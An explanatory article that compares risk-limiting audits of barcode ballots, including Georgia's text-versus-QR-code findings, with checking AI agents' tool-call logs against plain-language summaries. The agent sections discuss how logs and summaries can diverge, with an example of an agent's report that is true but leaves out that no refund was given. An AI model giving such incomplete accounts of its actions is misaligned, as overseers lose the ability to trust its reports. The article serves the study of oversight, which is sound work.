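# Checking AI agents' logs the way barcode ballots are audited: what carries over and what does not

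## What a ballot-marking device records and what an AI agent's log records

A ballot-marking device (BMD) is a computer that lets a voter make selections and prints them on a paper ballot. Some BMDs print each vote twice, in words and as a barcode or QR code, and the scanner counts only the code. Voters cannot read the code, but people can count the words by hand on a random sample of ballots and compare the result with the machine count, which is the idea behind a risk-limiting audit. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as file editors, command lines and web services. They also leave two records of the same events, a structured log for machines and a summary for people. Whether people can check the log by reading the summary, as they can check the code by counting the words, depends on who or what writes each record and who can see it.

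### One vote, from the screen to the total

A ballot-marking device (BMD) stores every ballot style its voters might need. A ballot style is the set of contests and candidates for one precinct and type of voter. In the usual design, which *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) describes, the voter inserts a sheet of paper that indicates which style to show. The voter then touches a candidate's name on the screen, such as Betsy Brown, the example that the manufacturer Election Systems & Software uses in *Barcodes in the Election Industry*. The software stores a choice that should match the name the voter touched, but the machine has not yet printed it.

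The device then prints the selections on the ballot in two forms. The printed text lists them in words, here "Betsy Brown". The code, a barcode or QR code, holds them in the form the scanner counts. In the manufacturer's example, the code contains no name, only the grid position 091511, which stands for column 9, row 15, page 1, side 1. Voters can read the text, but as the election-technology group Verified Voting explains, they have no direct way to interpret what the scanner will tabulate.

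In many places, the BMD's role ends once it has marked the paper ballot. Montgomery County's *Ballot Marking Device* (2024), a chapter for poll workers in Maryland, compares the machine to a pen and states that it cannot record votes. The voter carries the ballot to a separate scanner and can read it before it is counted. Some devices both print and cast the ballot, which can remove the chance to read it first.

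The scanner reads 091511, not the printed words, and looks up that position in a database that the local election office programmed beforehand. The database returns the name Betsy Brown, and the scanner writes a cast vote record, its electronic record of how it read one ballot. The official definition, in NIST's *Election Terminology Glossary*, includes the qualification "as interpreted by the voting system". *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) similarly distinguishes the reported vote, which is what the scanner took the ballot to contain, from the actual vote, which is what a person would find by examining the paper. The two match if there are no errors. Election officials hold the cast vote records, software adds them up, and the total is usually the first result the public sees. Some scanners keep no record of individual ballots and report only totals for each contest, which limits the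 kinds of audit that officials can run.

The lookup is easy to forget, and it can go wrong even when nothing else does. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist who writes on the blog Freedom to Tinker, gives the example of Antrim County, Michigan, in 2020, where the scanners interpreted the ballot positions differently from the county's central software. The totals looked wrong on election night, and a hand recount of the paper ballots corrected them before the county certified its results.

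Election Systems & Software uses the lookup to argue that scanners treat barcode ballots much like hand-marked ones. The scanner does not read names on a hand-marked ballot either. It finds a filled-in oval, works out the coordinates and consults the same database, producing an identical cast vote record. This seems right about the scanner, but voters who fill in an oval see the mark that the scanner will use, whereas voters with a barcode ballot see a translation of it. Appel objects only on this point. He accepts codes that identify a ballot style but wants to eliminate codes that hold votes.

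Not all BMDs have this split. Some fill in ovals on an ordinary ballot, and others print words that the scanner reads by optical character recognition, although Election Systems & Software says such systems still need a kind of barcode to tell which contest a name belongs to. Colorado banned QR codes on ballots in 2019. Georgia lawmakers postponed the state's move away from QR codes until 2028, as ABC News reported in *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026).

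Ballot secrecy means that nobody should be able to connect a cast ballot with the person who cast it. Officials therefore cannot go back to the voter and ask whether the paper is right once it is in the box. Only the voter knows what they selected, so they have to do any checking before casting the ballot.

### One agent action, from the call to the log entry

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes on its tool calls, returns the results and usually writes the log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly assigns reasoning to the model, and execution and the logging of every step to the harness.

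Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking. The model cannot do this itself, because it only produces output for other software to process. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude models emit a structured request, and other code runs the operation. The first step is therefore a request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness parses the request, may check it against permission rules or ask the user to approve it, and sends it on.

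The tool may be a few lines of code on the same computer, or it may belong to someone else. Here it would be the hotel's reservation service, which the harness might reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The service tries to cancel the booking and returns a result, with a flag if the call ended in an error. The harness adds this result to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model then outputs either another tool call or a final answer.

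All the model's information about the cancellation comes from that returned result. The model cannot observe the hotel's computers, and Anthropic notes that it never receives the code behind a tool either. If the harness returned a wrong or shortened result, the model would have little other information to use.

Somewhere in this loop the harness writes a tool-call record, a structured log entry giving the tool called, the inputs sent, the output returned and the time. An invented record for the hotel booking might look like this, with field names from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, part of the documentation for the software that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models:

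```json
{
  "event": "tool",
  "id": "call_7Qd2",
  "function": "cancel_booking",
  "arguments": {"booking_id": "H-2093"},
  "result": "{\"status\": \"cancelled\", \"refund\": 0.00}",
  "error": null,
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "completed": "2026-11-12T09:14:04Z"
}
```

The `function` field names the tool, and `arguments` holds the inputs that the model chose. The `id` matches a request to its result, which matters when several calls run at once. `result` holds what the tool returned, and `error` would describe a failure if there had been one. The last two fields record when the call started and ended. UK AISI also provides fields for a cancelled call and for a result that the software cut short, so a reader can tell a short result from a truncated one.

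The harness wrote this whole entry, but the booking number came from the model, the status and the refund came from the hotel's service, and the times came from a clock on the machine that ran the harness. "H-2093" is a little like 091511 on the ballot, because you need the hotel's database to learn which guest and which nights it refers to.

Anyone with some practice can read a log entry, unlike a barcode, but the file's format and size can make logs harder to read. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that the institute's software stores logs by default in a compact binary format, which people open through a viewer, and that a log can run to several gigabytes. The software includes a function for correcting scores that preserves the old value and the reason for the change, but a log's owner can also load the file, change any part of it and write it back, as with any ordinary file.

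The harness sometimes logs operations that it did not run. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers and sends the customer's software blocks describing what ran and what came back. A log entry made from those blocks is a copy of Anthropic's account.

### What agent logs contain and leave out

Real logs vary a good deal from this example. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares logging methods by where they record, what they record and how they capture it.

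A log can follow a whole run, single calls to models and tools, or the messages that pass between agents and other systems. Wang and colleagues found that single calls and other local activity were well covered, but exchanges across system boundaries were covered less consistently. For the hotel booking, a log may therefore show the call going out and the answer coming in but not what happened in between, perhaps because a second agent handled the request.

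The survey lists five sorts of content in agent logs: the context of the run (which agent was acting, and in what state), inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, the agent's stated reasoning, and the permissions under which it acted. Inputs, results and measurements are common. Reasoning and permissions are rarer because watching a program run does not automatically reveal them; someone has to make the system expose them. So a detailed log may show exactly which booking the agent cancelled, but not why, or whether anyone had authorised it to cancel bookings.

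Even inputs and results can be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open specification for monitoring software, recommends recording a tool's name and requires an error type when a call fails. It makes the arguments and the result opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. If an operator never switches them on, the log shows that `cancel_booking` ran at 09:14 but not the booking number or the refund. Privacy and storage costs are among the decent reasons to leave them off, but the resulting record is much less detailed than the one above. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that was not logged while the agent was running.

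Finally, they compare how systems capture events. Most systems place the logging code inside the harness or the framework it runs on. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside, at a gateway, a protocol or the operating system. One of these, AgentSight, watches encrypted connections and the core of the operating system without changing the agent's software. Logging from inside gives more context about what the agent was working on, but it depends on the software it reports on. Interception from outside catches activity that the inner log may miss, but somebody has to work out which agent and task each event belongs to. Few systems combine the two.

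### Three kinds of summary

A summary is a plain-language account of what an agent did. Summaries can have quite different authors, and who wrote one matters a great deal for checking a log.

The most familiar kind is the agent's own report at the end of a task, such as "I've cancelled your hotel booking." The same model that chose the actions writes this report from its context, which is separate from the log, and nothing requires it to check the log. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how the harness updates the history in that context and selects and compresses information before each new prompt. After a long task, the model may therefore be working from a condensed version of its earlier steps.

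Another model produces a digest by reading the log, often after the run. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, DiLLS, which summarises the work of several agents at different levels, from the overall plan down to single operations. Another system, Watson, uses only an agent's visible inputs and outputs to infer reasoning that the agent may have followed but did not itself write in the log. Wang and colleagues caution that the same log can yield different segments and labels depending on how the analysis is set up. Links from a digest back to the log entries help a reader find the source of a statement, but they do not guarantee that the statement is faithful or complete.

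The third kind uses no model, only a fixed template that takes fields from the log and sets them out by rule, for example "09:14:04, cancel_booking, booking H-2093: cancelled, refund 0.00". VCC, a tool in the survey, works in a roughly similar way. It parses raw logs as a compiler parses code and produces several views from the same parsed version. A template gives the same output for the same record every time, so its omissions are predictable. For example, a function in UK AISI's software produces short overviews of test runs, dropping images and cutting long strings by rule. However, a template copies any mistake in the log into the summary.

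The booking shows how these accounts can differ without anyone lying. The traveller got no refund. The template line includes that fact because the template has a field for it, while the agent's sentence is true but omits it. A digest might or might not include it, depending on what counts as important under its instructions.

The timing also differs. A BMD prints the words and the code on one sheet before the vote is counted. An agent's report or a digest normally arrives after the agent has made the booking, although a harness can show a readable version of a call and ask for approval before running it.

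The two chains match fairly well except in the last row. The voter was there when the selection was made, but who, if anyone, plays that role for an agent is an open question.

| | A vote on a BMD ballot | An action by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | The voter touches a name on the screen | The model emits a tool call |
| What happens next | The BMD prints the ballot | The harness sends the call, and a tool or outside service acts |
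| Record for machines | The code, which the BMD writes | The tool-call record, which the harness usually writes |
| Account for people | The printed text, which the BMD also writes | A summary from the agent, another model or a template |
| When people can read it | Before the vote counts | Usually after the action |
| What gives the identifiers meaning | The election office's database | The data of the tool or service |
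| What the record feeds into | The cast vote record, then the total | The log file, then viewers, digests and templates |
| Who saw the action happen | The voter | |

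## How a hand count of printed text checks a barcode count

A risk-limiting audit (RLA) is a hand check of randomly chosen ballots that limits the chance that a wrong reported winner goes uncorrected. With BMD ballots, auditors read the printed text and keep drawing ballots until the sample strongly supports the reported winner or they have read every ballot. Texas launched its first statewide RLA in November 2026, after a Senate race that James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported that 16 states already use the method.

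### What the risk limit caps

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit leaves the reported outcome standing when that outcome is wrong. With a 5% limit, an audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The 5% applies only to cases where the outcome is wrong, so nobody can work out from it how likely it is that the wrong person won.

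"Outcome" here means who won, not the exact tally. Scanners rarely count every vote in a large election correctly, and an RLA can properly end with some of those errors still in the totals. A full hand count is also an RLA, with a risk limit of zero.

Appel and colleagues consider an outcome wrong if it differs from what the voters expressed. Under Colorado's narrower test, an outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper would give a different result. Audits of BMD ballots can apply only the narrower test, because a hand count can compare the barcode with the printed text but not the text with what the voter touched on the screen.

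### The procedure, step by step

Colorado has run these audits in every statewide election since 2017, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) lists the steps in order. Most voters there mark their ballots with a pen, and Verified Voting notes that the state's ballot-marking devices are for accessibility. Ballots with barcodes would go through the same steps.

Officials start with a ballot manifest, a list of where every ballot is stored. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, give the example of 913 numbered boxes, with 301 ballots in box 1, 199 in box 2 and so on. Colorado's manifest also names the scanner and the batch. Counties have to compile it independently of the voting system because election workers sometimes scan a box twice or forget to scan one. If counties copied the manifest from the scanner's count, a forgotten box would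 be missing from the manifest too, and auditors could not draw a ballot from it.

Next, the county commits to its results. It checks that the number of cast vote records matches the number of ballot cards in the manifest, and that the records add up to the reported totals. It then computes a hash of the file of records, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and uploads the file and the hash to the state by the tenth day after the election.

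At a public meeting on the thirteenth day, people roll ten-sided dice to produce a number of at least 20 digits. In 2025 it was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). This number is the seed for a published random number generator, which picks ballots from the manifest. If the roll came earlier, anyone who controlled the records could make the selected ballots match and falsify the rest. Anyone with the seed, the manifests and the software can repeat the selection and get the same ballots.

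Audit board members from different parties then find each ballot, or watch county staff find it, and check the seals on its container against the custody log. They read the votes from the paper. They may look at the scanner's digital image, but only to confirm they have pulled the right ballot.

An auditor checking a BMD ballot must read the printed text, never the code. Appel and Stark rule out barcodes, digital images and electronic recounts as evidence of how people voted, because voters cannot check them or because software could have changed them. They write that relying on the voting system's own electronic record "amounts to asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty." An auditor who decoded the QR code with a phone would only repeat the scanner's reading, and would miss a code that disagreed with the printed text.

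Finally, the state compares the board's readings with the cast vote records. The audit stops if the evidence meets the risk limit. Otherwise, the state draws more ballots, and the audit can expand to a full hand count. If that count produces a different winner, its result replaces the reported one.

The hand check doesn't take long when the margin is wide. Appel and Stark estimate that retrieving a ballot and writing down the votes in two or three contests takes about two minutes, so 60 ballots would take about two hours.

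### Comparing ballots, comparing batches, or polling

Colorado usually uses ballot-level comparison, in which auditors check individual ballots against the machine's cast vote record for each one. In a batch comparison, they hand-count groups of ballots, such as all those from one precinct, and compare each subtotal with the machine's. Ballot polling uses no machine records apart from the reported winner. Auditors draw individual ballots, tally them and check whether the reported winner leads by enough in that tally.

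Ballot-level comparison needs the fewest ballots. Appel and Stark calculate that for California's 2018 primary for governor, it would have taken about 80 ballots statewide at a 5% risk limit, compared with 443 for ballot polling. Polling takes more ballots because the auditor has to detect a small lead among votes that may split almost evenly. In a comparison, nearly all ballots should match their records, so even a few dozen matches in a row are strong evidence. Halving the margin roughly doubles the comparison sample and roughly quadruples the polling sample.

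Comparing whole batches also takes a lot of work, because the number of batches auditors have to check depends on the margin and hardly at all on batch size. With 500 ballots in a typical precinct, they read about 500 times as many ballots as they would if they checked individual ballots. Stark (2023) estimated that a batch comparison of a statewide contest in California would involve about 26,700 ballots. A method that uses precinct totals to create stand-in records for individual ballots would need about 70.

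Ballot-level comparison, the most efficient method, is hard to use with BMD ballots. Auditors need a way to match each ballot with its record, such as a serial number on the paper. Princeton CITP's *Ballot-level comparison audits* explains the difficulty. If the BMD prints the number before the voter reads the ballot, the voter can note it down and use it to prove to a vote-buyer how they voted. If a machine prints it afterwards, that machine can mark the ballot when the voter is no longer looking. Some manufacturers leave the numbers out, as in the 2019 configuration of the ExpressVote models, so auditors have to use ballot polling, count batches, or rescan the ballots in a known order.

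In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) propose a way round part of this problem for scanners that print identifiers in random order. Auditors normally pick a record and then search a box for the matching ballot. With this method, they avoid the search by pulling a ballot at random, reading its identifier and looking up the record. This introduces a new risk, because a dishonest system could print the same identifier on many ballots, match them all to one honest record, and fill the remaining records with invented votes that no auditor would look up. The auditors therefore also have to check their sample for repeated identifiers. For Connecticut at a 1% margin, Fuller and colleagues calculate that the method needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

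### The mathematics of ballot-level comparison

The sample size depends mainly on the diluted margin, *m*. This is the winner's vote lead over the runner-up, divided by all the ballots auditors draw from, including those with no valid vote in the contest. In the California primary, two candidates advanced, so the relevant lead was second place's over third, which was 618,215 votes out of 7,060,646 ballots, or about 8.8%.

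Suppose the reported winner leads by 10% but actually lost or tied, because some barcodes name the winner while the printed text names the loser. Each such ballot adds a false vote to one side and takes a real one from the other, which moves the lead by two votes, so at least 5% of ballots must have false barcodes. The chance that a randomly drawn ballot's barcode matches its text is then at most 95%, and the chance that 61 random ballots all match is at most 0.95 to the 61st power, or about 4.4%. If all 61 match, either the reported winner won or something fairly unlikely happened.

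The usual formula generalises this. *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2010) introduced the simple form of the method, and *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, derives it in full. For each ballot, let *d* be the number of votes by which the cast vote record overstates the winner's lead compared with the text. It is 0 if they agree, 2 if the record shows the winner and the text shows the loser, and 1 if the record shows the winner and the text shows no vote. It is negative if the record understates the lead.

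If you add up *d* over every ballot, you get the reported lead minus the true lead. If the outcome is wrong, the true lead is zero or less, so *d* must average at least *m* per ballot. The auditors are testing whether it could be that high. With *n* ballots in the sample and no discrepancies, the Kaplan–Markov P-value is

*P* = (1 − *m*/2*g*)ⁿ

where *g* is a padding factor, set to 1.03905 in the Berkeley notes. Each discrepancy then multiplies *P* by 1/(1 − *d*/2*g*). The audit can stop once *P* is at or below the risk limit.

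The audit is like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, ballot after ballot, that the reported winner really won. At a 10% margin, each matching ballot raises the gambler's money by about 5%. A one-vote overstatement cuts it by almost half, and a two-vote overstatement leaves only about 4%. If the reported outcome is wrong, the gambler cannot expect to gain on any draw. The chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The P-value is 1 divided by the gambler's money, so $20 corresponds to 5%. Because the theorem covers every point in the game, auditors can check the P-value after each ballot and stop as soon as it falls to the limit.

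For a 10% margin and a 5% risk limit, the formula gives 60.7, which rounds up to 61 ballots. For a 1% margin, it gives 622. One discrepancy that overstates the margin by one vote adds about 13 ballots at the 10% margin and 136 at the 1% margin. The table rounds each total up to a whole ballot, so one such discrepancy raises the count from 61 to 75, not 74.

| Diluted margin | No discrepancies | One one-vote overstatement | One two-vote overstatement | 7 divided by the margin |
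|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 75 | 128 | 70 |
| 2% | 310 | 378 | 650 | 350 |
| 1% | 622 | 758 | 1,302 | 700 |

The last column is a rule of thumb that Appel and colleagues give for a 5% risk limit when the machine results are accurate. The exact formula comes to roughly 6.2 divided by the margin, so the rule gives a slightly larger sample than the formula requires. The extra ballots are too few to make up for even one overstatement, as the table shows, but the rule is about right for planning if you expect a few errors in both directions. Suppose one-vote overstatements and understatements each occur on one ballot in 1,000, and two-vote errors in each direction on one in 10,000. At a 1% margin, the formula then predicts 697 ballots, almost exactly the rule's 700.

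Planners who expect more errors need larger samples. The online calculator *rlacalc* takes the expected rates of each type of discrepancy as inputs. For a 1% margin, Fuller and colleagues quote around 1,200 ballots from it, nearly twice 622. The formula gives about that number if 3.5 in every 1,000 ballots have a one-vote overstatement.

The padding factor slightly increases the sample size. Without it (*g* = 1), 59 matching ballots would be enough at a 10% margin. But a single two-vote overstatement would then force a full hand count, even if the only cause was an auditor pulling the wrong ballot from the box. Checking two more ballots seems worthwhile to avoid that.

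Errors that understate the winner's lead shorten the audit, but by less than overstatements lengthen it. At a 10% margin, a one-vote understatement reduces the number of ballots to check by about 8, while a one-vote overstatement increases it by about 13.

### An election in which text and code disagree

In a hypothetical county, voters cast 100,000 BMD ballots in a race between Betsy Brown and Alan Ames. Going by the printed text, Brown has 52,000 votes and Ames has 48,000, but a software fault has put Ames's barcode on 7,000 ballots with Brown's name in the text. The scanner reads the barcodes correctly, so the county reports that Ames won by 55,000 to 45,000, a margin of 10%.

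Nothing in the 100,000 electronic records looks wrong. They match the manifest and add up to the reported total. Scanning the ballots again would give the same result.

The auditors plan to read 61 ballots. Since 7% of ballots are bad, they should expect about four bad ones in the sample, and the chance of seeing none is 1.2%. Suppose the first bad ballot turns up on the 20th draw. Its text lists Brown but its cast vote record lists Ames, so the record overstates Ames's lead by two votes. The P-value rises by a factor of nearly 27, and the auditors now need to read 128 ballots before they can stop, if they find no more bad ones. But they will find more, because a bad ballot comes up about once in every 14 draws, and each one adds about 67 ballots to the number they need. The required sample grows faster than the auditors can read it, so the audit ends in a full hand count of the text, which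 Brown wins by 4,000 votes.

The 1.2% chance of missing the fault is well below the 5% limit because the fault affects more ballots than were needed to change the winner. If only 5,000 ballots had false codes, enough for a tie, the chance of 61 matches in a row would be 4.4%. The limit has to cover the hardest case, where the errors are barely enough to change the winner.

Ballot polling would probably have led to a full count too, since Brown would have been ahead in the sample. But the auditors would have known only that the votes they were reading did not support the reported result, not that any code disagreed with its text.

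Now suppose the fault affects only 500 ballots, and the printed text shows that Ames won by 54,500 to 45,500. The county again reports 55,000 to 45,000. In about 74% of such audits, the code would match the text on all 61 sampled ballots, and nobody would learn that 500 voters had a code for the wrong candidate. The audit would still be right to confirm that Ames won. Checking whether every code matches its text requires a different test and a much larger sample.

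### Why the size of the electorate hardly matters

The formula does not include the number of voters. To overturn a 10% lead, false codes have to be on at least 5% of ballots, so a random draw has the same chance of hitting one whether there are 100,000 ballots or 10 million.

The fraction of ballots an audit reads is a poor measure of how good the audit is, though this runs against most people's intuition. Radcliffe reported that Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the Texas audit "worse than useless" and wanted a check of all the paper instead of a fraction of the votes. Talarico led by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 points, which implies roughly 10 million votes in total. If the state's equipment allowed a ballot-level comparison, a race with that margin would need about 51 ballots at a 5% risk limit. Reading a larger fraction would lower the risk further.

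The number of ballots does matter in very small contests. In a town with 1,000 ballots and a lead of 10 votes, the formula gives 622 draws, so officials might as well count every ballot.

Before drawing the sample, officials need a manifest that lists the batches of ballots and their sizes. To compile it without relying on the scanners, they normally have to handle every ballot, which can take far longer than the rest of the audit. Fuller and colleagues estimate that manifests account for 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. Shortcuts are risky because, as they point out, errors in the batch sizes of about the same proportion as the margin are enough to void the audit's guarantee.

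One proposal is to audit the manifest itself by sampling. Officials first estimate the size of each batch to within about 10% by weighing the ballots or measuring the stacks. They compare these estimates with the scanner's counts, which are usually more precise but which a fault or a hacker could have changed. If the two are reasonably close for every batch, officials draw some batches at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and count the ballots in them by hand. If all the hand counts agree closely with the scanner's, only a small share of ballots can be in batches with badly wrong sizes. Auditors subtract the known chance that this test misses a bad manifest from the risk limit, which leaves a smaller limit for the main audit.

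In their model of California at a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit about 27 times faster. These speedups were modelled, not measured in a real election. The design uses the scanner's count without assuming it is correct. The weights and the hand counts both come from outside the voting system.

### What the paper has to be

All of these calculations assume that a full hand count of the paper would find the true winner. The paper must therefore record the votes correctly and remain complete and unaltered. If someone swapped a box of ballots before the audit, the auditors could read every sheet correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Appel and Stark warn that an RLA of an unreliable paper record could even replace a correct outcome with an incorrect one.

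A compliance audit tests whether the paper is complete, unaltered and properly kept. Part of the audit is accounting. If a polling place received 1,000 blank sheets and returned 640 cast ballots and 12 spoiled ones, 348 blank sheets should be left. The number of cast ballots should not exceed the number of people who signed in. Appel and Stark want officials to take these numbers from the physical paper, for the same reason that the manifest cannot come from the scanner.

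The remaining checks cover custody and eligibility. Officials compare the numbers on tamper-evident seals with those recorded when staff applied them. They review custody logs and surveillance video, and confirm that at least two staff members were with the ballots whenever the ballots were not locked up or under surveillance. They check that each voter received the right ballot style, and that the count included all valid provisional ballots and no invalid ones. They also review the machines' event logs and complaints from voters and poll workers.

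Joe Oltmann, an activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, responded to the Texas audit by demanding a full hand count and the publication of every custody record. The formula addresses the first demand but not the second. A sample of 51 ballots is convincing only if people have good reason to believe the boxes hold the ballots that voters cast. Appel and Stark also want states to carry out compliance checks that the public can verify, and to publish the results.

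Custody records cannot show whether the paper correctly recorded the voter's choices. A voter using a pen makes the mark that auditors later read, but a BMD's software prints both the text and the code, and it could print the wrong name in both. Appel and colleagues argue that neither a compliance audit nor an RLA can detect this. They therefore reject the claim that an RLA of BMD ballots limits the risk of a wrong outcome, as they define it. The RLA can show that the scanner's count of the codes produced the same winner as the printed text, if no ballots are missing or altered.

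## What Georgia found when it compared printed text with QR codes

Georgia has probably compared printed text with QR codes on more ballots than any other state. Since 2020, its in-person voters have used the ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device (BMD) that prints QR codes. Its maker, Dominion, is now called Liberty Vote. BMD ballots made up more than 97% of all ballots in the May 2026 primary and the June runoff.

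The state runs two checks. County workers hand-count random batches of the paper ballots, but only for some contests. A separate company, Enhanced Voting, uses its own software to read the printed text for every contest on every ballot, but it relies on the scanners' images rather than the paper.

### Hand counts of random batches

Georgia's RLA is a batch comparison, and the state locks in the machine totals before the hand count starts. For the May primary, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger posted a hash of the batch totals file on social media the day the hand count began (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). Workers then count the printed text, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC's coverage of the 2024 audit.

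In November 2026 the state raised the number of audited contests from two to 20, covering six statewide races and all 14 for the US House, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that workers counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, at a risk limit of 5%. They checked 1,539,171 "vote opportunities", each of which is one ballot checked for one contest, or about one and a half contests per ballot. Of these, 99.98% matched the reported results, which leaves roughly 300 that did not. Officials considered that normal for a hand count, and Raffensperger certified the results, as Tagami (2026) reported in *It’s official*.

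This is good evidence about who won but weaker on how often a code disagreed with its text. If two ballots in a batch of 1,750 have codes for the wrong candidate, the hand count will differ from the machine's by two votes for each candidate, just as it would if a worker had put two ballots on the wrong pile. Opposite errors within a batch can also cancel out. In 2024, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly, and the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) put the differences in the other 61 within the expected error of a hand count. That is plausible, but batch totals alone cannot confirm it.

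### A second reading of every ballot

The image audit compares individual ballots. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 974* (2024) set it up as a pilot and required the auditing software to check the readable text and not to count from any QR code or barcode.

*Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Enhanced Voting does this. Its software uses optical character recognition to read the name of the ballot style, then looks up which contests should appear on the ballot. It reads each contest's title and the selection printed below it. It compares its reading with the cast vote record for that ballot, and its totals with the reported totals for each batch. If the software can't read something with enough confidence, a county official looks at the image.

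In May 2026 officials had to look at 23,655 images, 1.14% of the total, compared with 0.09% in 2025. Wilson and colleagues blame the increase on the long primary ballots, which gave the software more chances to fail, and on questions whose titles differed only in the last character, such as "Republican Party Question 1".

| Election | Type of ballot | Ballots | Discrepancies | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
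| May 2026 | BMD | 2,038,067 | 16 | 99 |
| May 2026 | Hand-marked | 43,833 | 143 | 3 |
| June 2026 | BMD | 1,079,408 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Hand-marked | 32,448 | 23 | 0 |

The 16 discrepancies on BMD ballots in May come to about one ballot in 127,000. None changed the winner in any of the 1,785 contests.

The 99 unreadable ballots don't count as discrepancies, because a discrepancy means that the audit read the text and it disagreed with the record. On 96 of them, faint printing or a poor scan hid at least one selection, and 86 of those came from Muscogee, Cherokee and Henry counties. On the other three, the scanner saved the back of the ballot as a blank page, although the original count included votes from it. In November 2025 Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2025) found two unreadable BMD ballots out of 1,564,630. The faults may be older than that, but a bad scan of the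 third column or the back would not have hidden votes on most earlier ballots, because they had none there. Enhanced Voting could still confirm the winners in May because the unreadable ballots were too few and too scattered to change who won, but it could not tell whether text and code agreed on those ballots.

The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) bases its claim on these numbers, but it also quotes Raffensperger as saying that no other state audits in this much detail. If he is right, there are no comparable figures with which to rank the states.

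The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* is accurate about the June discrepancies, but they were of different kinds. In 15 of the 23 cases, people or software read a voter's pen mark differently, which rarely happens with printed words. Another came from files exported at different times. The other seven were more serious. In McDuffie County, the original count recorded no vote in one contest on seven clearly marked ballots, possibly because of a printing fault.

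### A "Yes" that became a "No"

Twelve of the 16 BMD discrepancies in May came from one scanner in Candler County. They involved a local board seat and a sales-tax question, and they began when Reagan Donaldson, a candidate for the board, was disqualified. Officials appear to have removed Donaldson from the scanner's ballot definition, its list of contests and choices, but not from the marking device's.

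The QR code stores votes by position, so removing one name moves everything after it. Here is a simplified version of the two lists, with the order assumed for illustration:

| Position | Marking device's list | Scanner's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remaining candidate | Remaining candidate |
| 2 | Donaldson | Write-in |
| 3 | Write-in | Tax: Yes |
| 4 | Tax: Yes | Tax: No |
| 5 | Tax: No | Whatever comes next |

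A voter who chose "Yes" on the tax received a ballot with "Yes" printed on it and a code for position 4. In the marking device's list, position 4 was "Yes", so the code agreed with the text. The scanner had a different list, in which position 4 was "No", so it recorded "No". The same mismatch caused it to record votes for Donaldson as write-ins.

Enhanced Voting inferred this from the pattern of shifted votes and did not decode these QR codes by hand. The explanation fits both changes Enhanced Voting found. A thirteenth ballot, in Gordon County, had the same problem in a US House contest, also after a candidate's disqualification.

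Wilson and colleagues conclude that the outcome on the tax was safe because the margin was greater than 12 votes. A margin above 12 isn't quite enough by itself, because changing a "Yes" to a "No" moves the margin by two votes, so 12 changes would move it by 24. The actual margin may have been far larger. Wilson and colleagues also state that officials corrected the problems in their report before final certification.

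The May hand count would not have caught this fault because it covered only the Republican race for US Senate and the Democratic race for governor, not a local board seat or a tax question in Candler County.

A fairly simple check can prevent mismatched lists. On Freedom to Tinker, Appel describes a design by VotingWorks, a non-profit that makes voting equipment and runs audits. Each ballot has a QR code containing a hash of the whole ballot layout, and if the scanner's layout has a different hash, the mismatch shows up immediately. VotingWorks designed this for hand-marked ballots, but the same check on a BMD ballot would probably have stopped the Candler scanner at the first sheet.

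### One ballot with another ballot's record

The other three discrepancies came from one scanner at Fulton County's central count. When a Liberty Vote scanner saves the image of a ballot, it attaches an AuditMark, a written version of the votes it recorded. On these three ballots, the AuditMark matched the cast vote record, but the printed text showed different votes.

Enhanced Voting decoded the three QR codes by hand, and each matched its printed text. The scanner had apparently attached the record of an earlier ballot, usually the one just before, and the system had counted that record. In effect, it counted one voter's choices twice and left out another's. Wilson and colleagues do not know why this happened. An auditor who compared only the AuditMark with the cast vote record would have found nothing wrong, because the same scanner produced both.

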